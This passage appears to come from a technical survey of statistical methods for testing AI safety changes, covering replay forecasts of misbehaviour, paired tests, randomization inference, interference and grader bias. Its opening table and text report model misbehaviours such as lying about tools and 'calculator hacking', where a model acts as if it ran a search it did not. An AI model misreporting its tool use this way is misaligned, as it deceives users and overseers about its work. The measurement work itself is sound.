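|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the GPT‑5-series forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically give a forecast of about 7 or 15. OpenAI puts the largest errors at roughly tenfold, but calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

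Williams and colleagues also compared the replay forecasts with two simpler methods. The first assumed that GPT‑5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT‑5.2. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which is encouraging, although a developer cannot know before release which behaviours those will be. The second method extrapolated from OpenAI's test sets of difficult prompts. Replay was more accurate for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the results.

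These p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each behaviour, the analyst records how much more accurate one method was than the other, then recalculates the average difference with every possible combination of plus and minus signs. Nine behaviours give 512 combinations, and 24 of them produce an average at least as favourable to replay as the observed one, so the p-value is 24/512 = 0.047. The calculation is the same as in a randomization test, but nobody assigned behaviours to methods at random. The result therefore depends on the assumption that, if the methods were equally good, each behaviour would be equally likely to favour either one, independently of the others.

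To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT‑5.4 on its own conversations and compared the new answers with the original ones, which they should have matched. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a mismatch in how the two systems generated answers, which OpenAI has since fixed.

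They also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this, but the variation is still a strong reason to compare versions on the same traffic rather than before and after a release.

Replay cannot measure very rare harms, and OpenAI sets the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three older models contained about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour that rare would appear only about once in each, on average. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

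The open-ended search for new misbehaviour partly addresses the GPT‑4o problem, because it can find harms that nobody thought to measure. Williams and colleagues show that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT‑5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. But that is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they looked for it in retrospect.

### Two answers to every prompt

In a live test, each request goes to one arm, so the other arm's answer is never observed. In replay, both versions can answer every prompt, so it doesn't matter if the original users had unequal chances of receiving the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a replay comparison based on records of the company's own staff using coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continued the same trajectories, while another model simulated the responses of outside tools so that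 neither could damage live systems. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, but nearly all of this was low in severity. Both models had failures at the second-highest severity level at a rate of 0.01%, and neither had any at the highest.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT‑6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment evaluations does not establish reliability across settings.

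Because the answers come in pairs, analysts can use McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which the versions disagree. Suppose both versions answer 100,000 prompts:

| | New version harmful | New version harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 10 | 20 |
| Old version harmless | 5 | 99,965 |

Let b be the number of prompts where only the new version is harmful, and c the number where only the old one is. If the versions are equally harmful, each of the b + c disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The one-sided p-value is therefore

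p = ∑ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from 0 to b

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the disagreements. With b = 5 and c = 20, p is 0.002, or 0.004 for a two-sided test.

The difference of 15 harmful answers is 3.0 standard errors from zero. In a live test that split 100,000 similar requests evenly, the expected counts would be 15 harmful answers from the old version and 7.5 from the new one, a difference of 1.6 standard errors. Doubling the live traffic to match the number of answers in the replay would raise this to 2.2. The replay's remaining advantage comes from the 10 prompts that both versions got wrong, which cancel out in the paired comparison.

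McNemar's test also avoids the earlier difficulty with the average null. If the prompts are independent random draws from the traffic, the test is exactly valid for the hypothesis that both versions have the same average rate of harm, even if the new version is better on some prompts and worse on others. Prompts from the same user are not independent, and the simplest remedy is to draw only one prompt per user.

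The uncertainty has different sources here, because nobody is assigning units to arms. One source is the choice of prompts, and the other is the randomness of the models' answers. Suppose each version answers n prompts k times each. The variance of the estimated difference in harm rates is then

(σ² + v/k) / n

where σ² measures how much the true difference varies between prompts, and v is the average variance due to random answers. Generating more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. For a fixed total of M = nk answers per version, the variance is (kσ² + v)/M, which is smallest when k = 1. Developers should therefore spend extra computing on new prompts instead of repeated answers, as long as they have more prompts to use.

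*SafeStart* (2026) applies paired tests to models running in a lower-compute mode that activates fewer of their internal components. The researchers fixed the analysis before generating any answers on the test set. They counted the proposed remedy as no worse than the original model if the upper limit for the increase in harmful answers was below 3 percentage points. They also reran the original model with the requests in a different order, to see how many verdicts changed with no change to the model. A 3-point margin may suit a benchmark of adversarial requests, but it would be far too loose for ordinary traffic, where a harmful-answer rate of even 0.1% would be high.

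Pairing does not remove errors that affect the two versions differently. OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations suggested that GPT‑5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT‑5.4. OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal details caused false positives, perhaps more for one model than the other.

### Choosing between a live test and a replay

Replay leaves out what users do next. If a stricter policy refuses a request, the user may give up, reword it or go to another service, but the replay ends with the refusal. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts from simulating further turns, but this is less reassuring for a safeguard whose main effect is on users' behaviour, such as one that makes attackers try harder. A live test includes these reactions, so it is the better choice when they matter or when a single answer isn't enough to measure the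 outcome, such as whether a legitimate user finished a task.

Replay is the better choice when a mistake could be serious, because no user sees the candidate's answers. It also suits comparisons that a small ramp could not resolve, provided the harm is common enough to appear in the logs. It can also include accounts that a live test must leave out, such as those of customers who have opted out of new models, if the developer has permission to use their past conversations.

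Replays can also involve unequal probabilities, because some conversations may be more likely to be selected than others. In the earlier service with 100,000 accounts, high-risk accounts made up 10% of the total but only 1.2% of the controls, because the developer treated 90% of them. A replay that used only the controls' conversations would therefore include very few of the riskiest users. Weighting each account's results by 1/(1 − e_i) corrects this. For rare harms, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling the prompts most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for it. Weighting cannot make up for groups that the sample excludes entirely, such as the business accounts in OpenAI's study.

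The two designs can also estimate different averages. OpenAI's method samples messages, so a person who sends 1,000 messages counts 1,000 times as much as a person who sends one. A live test that assigns users and records whether each one experienced harm gives every user equal weight.

Many developers will want to use both methods, starting with the cheaper and safer one. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank does this for its customer-service agents. Customers in a replayed conversation can't react to what the agent says, and Nubank partly makes up for this by using simulated customers who respond. The team screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then ran a live A/B test of the selected model. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage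 points, with no significant change in how likely customers were to recommend the service.

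## Where AI traffic can break the test's assumptions

A randomization test on live AI traffic assumes that every unit could have landed in either arm, that the log holds the probabilities the developer actually used, and that the analyst redraws the same units the developer assigned. To interpret the result, a developer usually also assumes that units do not affect one another and that monitoring works equally well in both arms. AI services can violate any of these assumptions. Some violations make the p-value wrong, while others leave it correct, but for a claim the developer did not mean to test.

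### Requests with only one possible arm

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions probably include most of the dangerous requests.

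Suppose a developer with the same routing wants to know whether its stronger model gives more dangerous answers to virology questions than its weaker one. Live traffic can't answer this, because the weaker model handles nearly all the virology questions, and the few that reach the stronger model either looked harmless or were missed by the classifier. A flagged request has probability 0 of reaching the stronger model, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator would divide by zero. In the centred count S, the request contributes W_i − e_i = 0 in the real data and in every redraw, so the test is still valid but flagged requests don't affect it.

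The developer can instead randomize accounts between two versions of the classifier. In August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with a narrower one that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. An experiment comparing the two versions, with the same fallback model in both arms, would have covered only some requests:

| Kind of biology request | Launch classifier | August classifier | Could the arms differ? |
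|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign, allowed by both | Fable | Fable | no |
| Benign, blocked only at launch | Opus | Fable | yes |
| Dual-use or harmful, blocked by both | Opus | Opus | no |

A good result would support letting the middle group through, but it would not show how Fable handles dual-use requests, such as those on toxicology or molecular design.

Including accounts that the change could not affect also adds noise. Suppose each account has a 50% chance of getting a new classifier, and 390 accounts cause harm. For 360 of them, the old and new classifiers agreed on every request, and 180 of these are treated. Of the other 30, 10 are treated and 20 are controls. Across all 390 accounts, the treated count is 190, which is 0.5 standard deviations below the expected 195. Among the 30, it is 10, which is 1.8 standard deviations below the expected 15.

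To find those accounts, the developer has to run both classifiers on every request and record what the unassigned one would have done. Microsoft calls this counterfactual logging, and used it to find the Bing users who would have seen a new weather feature. An account should enter the analysis at the first request on which the classifiers disagree. Until then, it would have received the same treatment in either arm, so its arm cannot have affected whether it reached that request. Later requests may depend on the arm, because users behave differently after a refusal than after an answer.

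Some requests near the boundary may be safe enough to randomize. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block. A developer could randomly select one account in ten and allow its requests in the margin, which would show how much harm the margin prevents and how much legitimate use it blocks. For clearly harmful requests, the developer would need to use a replay instead.

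The possible routes can also differ between accounts that send the same request. Anthropic is adding account trust signals to the checks on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. With such a system, a developer has to look for assignment probabilities of 0 and 1 for each account rather than each topic.

Even among units that could have been assigned to either arm, a significant result may come from a small group. *The Reach of Treatment Effects* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives an upper limit on how large an unaffected group could be. The analyst orders the units by a characteristic chosen in advance, such as a past risk score, and tests the sharp null in every block of neighbouring units. The limit is the size of the largest block in which the test does not reject. In an experiment that gave professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task, the 95% limit for writing quality was 25.6% of participants.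 The blocks of that size where the test did not reject contained people who already wrote well.

### Arms that change after the draw

The random draw decides which arm a unit starts in, but later events can change which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a conversation that falls back to the Opus model stays there until the user switches it back. Users can turn automatic switching off, and companies that build on the model must configure fallbacks themselves. The classifiers that trigger fallbacks scan files, search results and the model's memory as well as the user's latest message, so content the user never typed can cause a fallback.

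Grouping accounts by the model that answered them can therefore make two equally safe models appear to differ greatly in safety. Suppose a developer assigns 5,000 accounts to a new model and 5,000 to an equally safe old one. In each arm, 20 of the 100 risky accounts and 5 of the 4,900 ordinary accounts cause harm. Every risky account in the new model's arm falls back to the old model.

| Grouping | New model | Old model |
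|---|---|---|
| By assigned arm | 25 of 5,000 harmful (0.50%) | 25 of 5,000 harmful (0.50%) |
| By the model that answered | 5 of 4,900 harmful (0.10%) | 45 of 5,100 harmful (0.88%) |

In the second row, harm appears more than eight times as common with the old model, only because the risky accounts ended up there.

Analysts can solve this by keeping every unit in the arm it was randomly assigned to, which medical statisticians call analysis by intention to treat. The test is then exact even if units switch later. It measures the effect of offering the new version together with its fallbacks, which is usually what matters for a release decision, but not how the new model would behave if it answered every request itself.

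Switching also makes real effects harder to detect. If fallbacks remove a fifth of the effect, the experiment needs about 1.6 times as many accounts (1/0.8²). *Randomization Test for the Specification of Interference Structure* (2023) describes a simulation in which only 80% of the units offered a treatment took it. The paper's test still controlled false rejections but had slightly less power.

Analysts also have to decide whether to leave out data from outages. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that the switcher that chooses a model for each GPT‑5 request failed for part of a day in August 2025, and users got worse answers than OpenAI had intended. An analyst could drop the hours affected by such an outage from both arms, provided that nobody looked at the outcomes before choosing which hours to drop.

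Dropping the affected accounts is riskier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that at first sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Heavy users are more likely to have a message misrouted because they send more of them, so dropping every affected account would remove many heavy users. If one arm relied more on the faulty servers, it would lose more heavy users than the other. Shuffling labels after leaving out participants is valid only if the exclusions have not disturbed the random assignment, an assumption Li and Zhang state explicitly in their own analysis.

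Comparing the arms can't reveal a fault that affects both equally. In an experiment at Microsoft News, a configuration error removed the search box from both versions of a page. Microsoft noticed the large drop in satisfaction only by comparing the experiment's users with a standard control group that ran none of the experiment's code.

### Checking the treated counts

A fault in the draw itself is more serious than a change after it, because the redraws then come from the wrong distribution. The basic check is to compare the number treated in each cohort, n_c, with the number the logged probabilities predict:

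z_c = (n_c − ∑ e_i) / √(∑ e_i(1 − e_i)), with the sums over cohort c

If 200,000 accounts each have a logged treatment probability of 5%, the expected number treated is 10,000, with a standard deviation of 97. A count of 9,600 would be 4.1 standard deviations below the expected number and would almost certainly mean a fault.

Online companies call such a discrepancy a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* says the company withholds an experiment's results until the counts pass this kind of test, with a p-value threshold of 0.0005. Chance alone would make about one experiment in 2,000 fail, but about 6% failed in a recent analysis. Microsoft also checks each segment of users separately. Separate checks matter when assignment probabilities are unequal, because 400 missing treated accounts in one cohort and 400 extra in another would leave the total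 number of treated accounts unchanged.

A chi-squared test of the counts keeps its stated error rate only if the analyst runs it once. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential version for developers who check the counts throughout a ramp.

The check can miss an error that affects only the harmful accounts. Suppose 200,000 accounts each have a 10% chance of getting a new safeguard that does nothing, and 200 of the accounts are harmful, including 20 treated ones. As those 20 begin to look dangerous, staff move them back to the old safeguard and overwrite their original assignment in the log. The treated count falls by 20, or 0.15 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. But the log now shows all 200 harmful accounts as controls, so the useless safeguard appears to prevent all harm, with a one-sided p-value of 0.9^200, or less than one in a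 billion.

Developers can guard against this by storing the original draw where nobody can change it. If the system assigns accounts with a hash function, the analyst can also recalculate every account's arm from its identifier and compare it with the log, which would catch all 20 overrides.

### How much a wrong probability matters

Small errors in the probabilities will sometimes pass the count check, so it is useful to know how much damage they can do. As explained earlier, they can raise the false rejection rate by at most d, the total variation distance between the assignment distribution in the log and the true one. Berrett and colleagues prove that no general bound can be much better, because for the unrestricted test with many redraws there is a statistic and a level α for which the excess nearly equals d. To estimate d, they use Pinsker's inequality, which for small errors δ_i in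 the treatment probabilities gives approximately

d ≤ ½ √( ∑ δ_i² / (e_i(1 − e_i)) )

Suppose the log records a 5% treatment probability for each of 100,000 accounts, but the true probability was 5.1%. The count check would usually miss this, because 100 extra treated accounts are only about 1.5 standard deviations above the expected count. The formula gives a distance of up to about 0.7, so the bound allows the false rejection rate to rise from 5% to 75%.

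The bound is much tighter when the test counts harmful units, because the sum only needs to include those units. With 100 harmful accounts, the distance is at most about 0.02 and the false rejection rate is at most about 7%. Small logging errors therefore do less damage when harms are rare, although rare harms also limit the test's power. Shuffling within cohorts removes this error.

*Pearson Chi-squared Conditional Randomization Test* (2021) includes a simulation that redraws a continuous variable instead of arms. When the assumed standard deviation was off by 4%, one version of the test rejected a true null 59.5% of the time instead of the intended 10%. A version that allows for the error kept the rate to 10%.

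Another way to allow for errors is to calculate how wrong the probabilities would have to be to overturn the result. In the earlier example with five harmful accounts, all of them controls, the one-sided p-value was 0.020. If every account's true odds of treatment were the logged odds divided by 1.2, the p-value would be 0.029. Dividing by 1.5 would raise it to 0.045, and it would pass 0.05 at a factor just above 1.6. *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs* (2022) develops this kind of worst-case analysis for matched comparisons.

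The rarity of harm does not protect weighted estimates in this way. If the log shows 1% when the true probability was 1.2%, each harmful treated account counts as 100 accounts instead of 83. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator then makes a safeguard with no effect appear to raise harm by about 20%. In a single cohort, the Hájek estimator cancels the error. When probabilities change during the experiment, *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) notes that weighted estimates stay unbiased only if the analyst uses the true probability at each step. A ramp that responds to earlier results needs the re-run procedure described above, even if its log is accurate.

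### Messages, users and contracts

A developer that assigns interventions by user will often measure outcomes by message, because harm happens in messages. All of a user's messages are in the same arm, so the analyst has to redraw the assignments user by user.

Suppose each user independently has a 50% chance of treatment. Three users each send 10 harmful messages, and all three are controls. Redrawing the assignment for each user gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5³ = 0.125. Redrawing it separately for each message gives 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion, because this treats three random assignments as 30.

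More users do not fix the problem. With 20 such users, the number of harmful treated messages has a standard deviation of 22, but redrawing messages gives a standard deviation of 7. A 5% test would then reject a true null about half the time. If user u sends m_u harmful messages, redrawing messages understates the variance by a factor of

∑ m_u² e_u(1 − e_u) / ∑ m_u e_u(1 − e_u)

If users are randomized but the test treats their messages as independently assigned, it understates the variance of the estimated effect. When every harmful user sends 10 harmful messages, it understates the variance by a factor of 10. A single persistent attacker can make the error much larger. If 100 users send one harmful message each, one attacker sends 100, and all have the same assignment probability, the factor is about 50.

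LinkedIn has the same problem with its business customers. Ba, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities*, describe how the company assigns whole contracts but measures results per seat (individual user). Some contracts have 2 to 10 seats and others 10,000 or more. Many analysts at the company used to treat the seats as independent. The correct method adds up the outcomes and seats in each contract, then divides total outcomes by total seats for each arm. In a randomization test, the analyst redraws the contracts' assignments and recalculates both totals every time.

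Assigning contracts instead of seats leaves far fewer units, since LinkedIn has at least 100 times as many seats as contracts. The largest contract can also dominate the comparison. Predicting each contract's outcome from earlier data helps with both problems. Ba and colleagues report that machine-learning predictions cut the variance by up to 30% more than LinkedIn's standard adjustment.

Choosing a smaller unit would give more power but can create problems. If a developer assigns individual conversations, a user may see both versions and notice the difference. A model with memory can also carry information from a treated conversation into a control one, so the control conversation's outcome depends on how the earlier conversation was assigned.

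### When one account affects another

A person with several accounts creates the same kind of interference. Suppose 1,000 abusers each have two accounts, and each account independently has a 50% chance of getting a stricter safeguard. Determined abusers can get past the safeguard, but it is a nuisance. Each abuser causes harm through one account a month, and picks a control account if they have one.

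| The abuser's accounts | Abusers | Harmful treated accounts | Harmful controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both treated | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| One treated, one control | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Both controls | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The two arms have 1,000 accounts each, so the safeguard seems to prevent two thirds of the harm. It actually prevents none, and releasing it to everyone would leave 1,000 harmful accounts a month. At a 1% ramp, almost every abuser with a treated account also has a control account, so the safeguard seems to prevent about 99% of the harm. An apparent benefit that shrinks as the ramp grows is therefore a warning sign of displacement.

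The randomization test has not made an error here. With interference, unit i's outcome can depend on the whole list of assignments, so it is written Y_i(w). The usual test is still exact for the null that no assignment would change any outcome:

Y_i(w) = Y_i(w′) for every unit i and all possible assignments w and w′

*Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (Yanagi, 2026) splits this null into the claim that other units' arms have no effect on a unit (no spillover) and the claim that the unit's own arm has no effect on it. Rejecting the combined null shows that at least one of these claims is false. In the example, the assignments did change which accounts caused harm, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the safeguard reduces harm.

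Neither claim alone determines every potential outcome, so testing either one requires restricting the redraws. To test for spillover, the analyst picks some focal units in advance, holds their arms fixed and redraws everyone else's. If there is no spillover, the focal units' outcomes stay the same in every redraw. Redrawing is easy with independent assignment because each remaining unit keeps its own probability.

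When an abuser has two accounts, the focal unit could be the older one. Suppose eight focal accounts are harmful, all are controls, and seven of their partner accounts are treated. If each partner had a 50% chance of treatment, the probability that at least seven would be treated is 9/256, or 0.035. This is evidence that the safeguard on one account shifts harm to the other.

To test the effect of a unit's own arm while allowing for spillover, the analyst needs an assumption about how spillover works. Yanagi assumes that a unit's outcome depends only on its own arm and the number of treated units in its group. Under this assumption, if a unit's own arm has no effect, shuffling the labels within each group leaves all outcomes unchanged, because the number treated stays the same. *Randomization Test for the Specification of Interference Structure* gives a way to check such assumptions. *Randomization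 inference with general interference and censoring* (2018) inverts randomization tests to get confidence sets for the parameters of an interference model.

A developer might first test for spillover and use the result to choose the next test. As in the adaptive releases described earlier, the second test should use only redraws that would have led to the same choice. Yanagi shows how to identify them.

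### Assigning groups or time periods

A better design can prevent much of the interference. If the developer links accounts by payment card, device or organisation and assigns each linked group as a whole, the abusers in the example can't move to an account with weaker safeguards. About 500 abusers would be treated and 500 would be controls, with equal rates of harm in both arms. The developer has to choose one assignment probability for each group, even if it contains both high-risk and ordinary accounts, and the analyst has to redraw assignments for whole groups instead of individual accounts. Abusers who hide the links between their accounts will still cause some interference.

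Researchers can also measure spillover by varying the treated share between groups. In the design that Yanagi studies, they first randomly choose what share of each group to treat, such as 10% or 50%, and then randomly choose which members to treat. If controls in the 50% groups cause more harm than controls in the 10% groups, spillover is a likely explanation.

The developer can also switch the whole service between the two safeguards at random times. Every account then has the same safeguard at any moment, so abusers gain nothing by moving to another account. But the unit is now the time period, so two weeks of daily switching give only 14 units, however many accounts the service has. Abusers may also wait for a day with the weaker safeguard, or an attack that starts on one day may continue into the next. The test remains exact for the null hypothesis that no schedule would change any outcome,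 but the estimate can be wrong in the same way as before. Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer units.

Training on experimental traffic causes interference that assigning accounts in groups cannot fix. Microsoft warns that if both arms share a component that learns from user data, improvements from the treated arm also reach the control arm and make the treatment look less useful than it is. An AI developer would have this problem if it retrained a shared classifier on conversations from both arms. The developer could freeze the shared components until the experiment ends or train a separate copy for each arm.

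### Graders and reports

All these tests use the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. Suppose each arm produces 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful. An automatic grader catches 80% of harmful answers from the old model but only 60% from the new one, perhaps because the new model words them differently. The records then show 800 harmful answers from the old model and 600 from the new one. If each answer comes from a different user, that is 5.3 standard deviations from an even split. The test correctly detects that the arm affects the grader's verdicts, but the two models are equally harmful.

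False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. If the true rate of harm is 0.01% for both models, but the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the old model's harmless answers and 0.2% of the new model's, the recorded rates are about 0.11% and 0.21%, and the new model seems nearly twice as harmful.

Hiding the arm from the grader prevents deliberate bias but not this error, because the two models' answers really do look different. The developer has to measure the error in each arm by having people regrade a random sample. If the grader catches a share s of harmful answers and flags a share f of harmless ones, a recorded rate r corresponds to a true rate of

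(r − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, this gives 0.8%/0.8 = 1% for one arm and 0.6%/0.6 = 1% for the other. False alarms are easy to remove, since people need to recheck only the flagged answers. Estimating how many harmful answers the grader misses takes far more work, because they are rare and mixed in with a huge number of harmless ones.

Counting only the harms that users report is even worse, because users may report one safeguard's mistakes more often than another's. Fable 5 tells users when a fallback occurs, and Anthropic's help page invites them to report mistaken ones. A safeguard that blocks requests without explanation would probably get fewer complaints for the same number of mistakes. Suppose two safeguards each wrongly block 100 users, and 15 users complain about one and 5 about the other. With equal assignment probabilities, the two-sided p-value is 0.04, even though both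 safeguards made the same number of mistakes.

A random sample of conversations from each arm would avoid this, but privacy rules may prevent it. After its routing fault, Anthropic said its controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. The company has since begun keeping all traffic on Fable-class models for 30 days for safety purposes, which might make such sampling easier.

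Some reports come from outside the service and do not identify an account. For example, a report of an attack might name an organisation with several accounts. *Randomized Experiments with Ambiguous Record Linkage* (Ferman and Finamor, 2026) shows that the analyst does not have to guess which account was responsible. Instead, the analyst gives every account that matches a report the sum of all the outcomes it could be linked to. Under the sharp null these sums do not depend on the assignment, so the usual test is exact. With independent assignment, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is also unbiased, because the arms of wrongly matched accounts are unrelated to the arm of the right one.

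The method usually gives less precise estimates than exact matching. It also assumes that the true account is always among the matches, that assignment does not affect the matching, and that accounts do not interfere with one another. It can therefore handle uncertainty about which account a report refers to, but not an abuser who moves between accounts.

### Conversations that end early

A safeguard can also change whose outcomes the developer sees. Suppose 1,000 users in each arm start a legitimate task. In the control arm, everyone stays and 800 finish. In the treated arm, wrongful refusals drive 200 users away, and 700 of the remaining 800 finish. Among users who stayed, the completion rate is 87.5% in the treated arm and 80% in the control arm, so the new safeguard looks better although 100 fewer people finished.

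Ba and colleagues warn of the same effect at LinkedIn, where a bad feature can drive away less active users and so raise the average revenue per remaining user. The number of contracts in each arm would look normal, because a contract counts as long as anyone in it is active. They therefore also check the number of seats. In the example above, 800 treated users and 1,000 controls have recorded outcomes, a split 4.7 standard deviations from even.

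Filters that remove suspicious accounts can have a similar effect. When Microsoft's MSN site tested a carousel with 16 cards instead of 12, the larger carousel made some users so active that a filter removed them as bots, and engagement appeared to fall. The count check revealed a problem, and the result reversed once Microsoft corrected the error. An AI developer that leaves banned accounts out of its analysis could make the same mistake if the new safeguard changes who gets banned.

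The best fix is to define the outcome for every assigned unit. A user who leaves has not finished the task, so the analyst can record a failure, and the completion rates become 80% and 70%. Harm is harder to define this way, because a user who leaves after a refusal may get dangerous help elsewhere. The analyst can record only that no harm happened on this service, so the result applies only to that service.

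When no such definition makes sense, the analyst can limit the test to the units whose outcomes the developer would have recorded in either arm. Nobody knows exactly which units those are, so *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (2026) runs the test on every group that fits the data and takes the largest p-value. The search is practical for yes-or-no outcomes when the number of treated units is fixed. As more outcomes go missing, more groups fit the data, and the test is less likely to detect a real effect.
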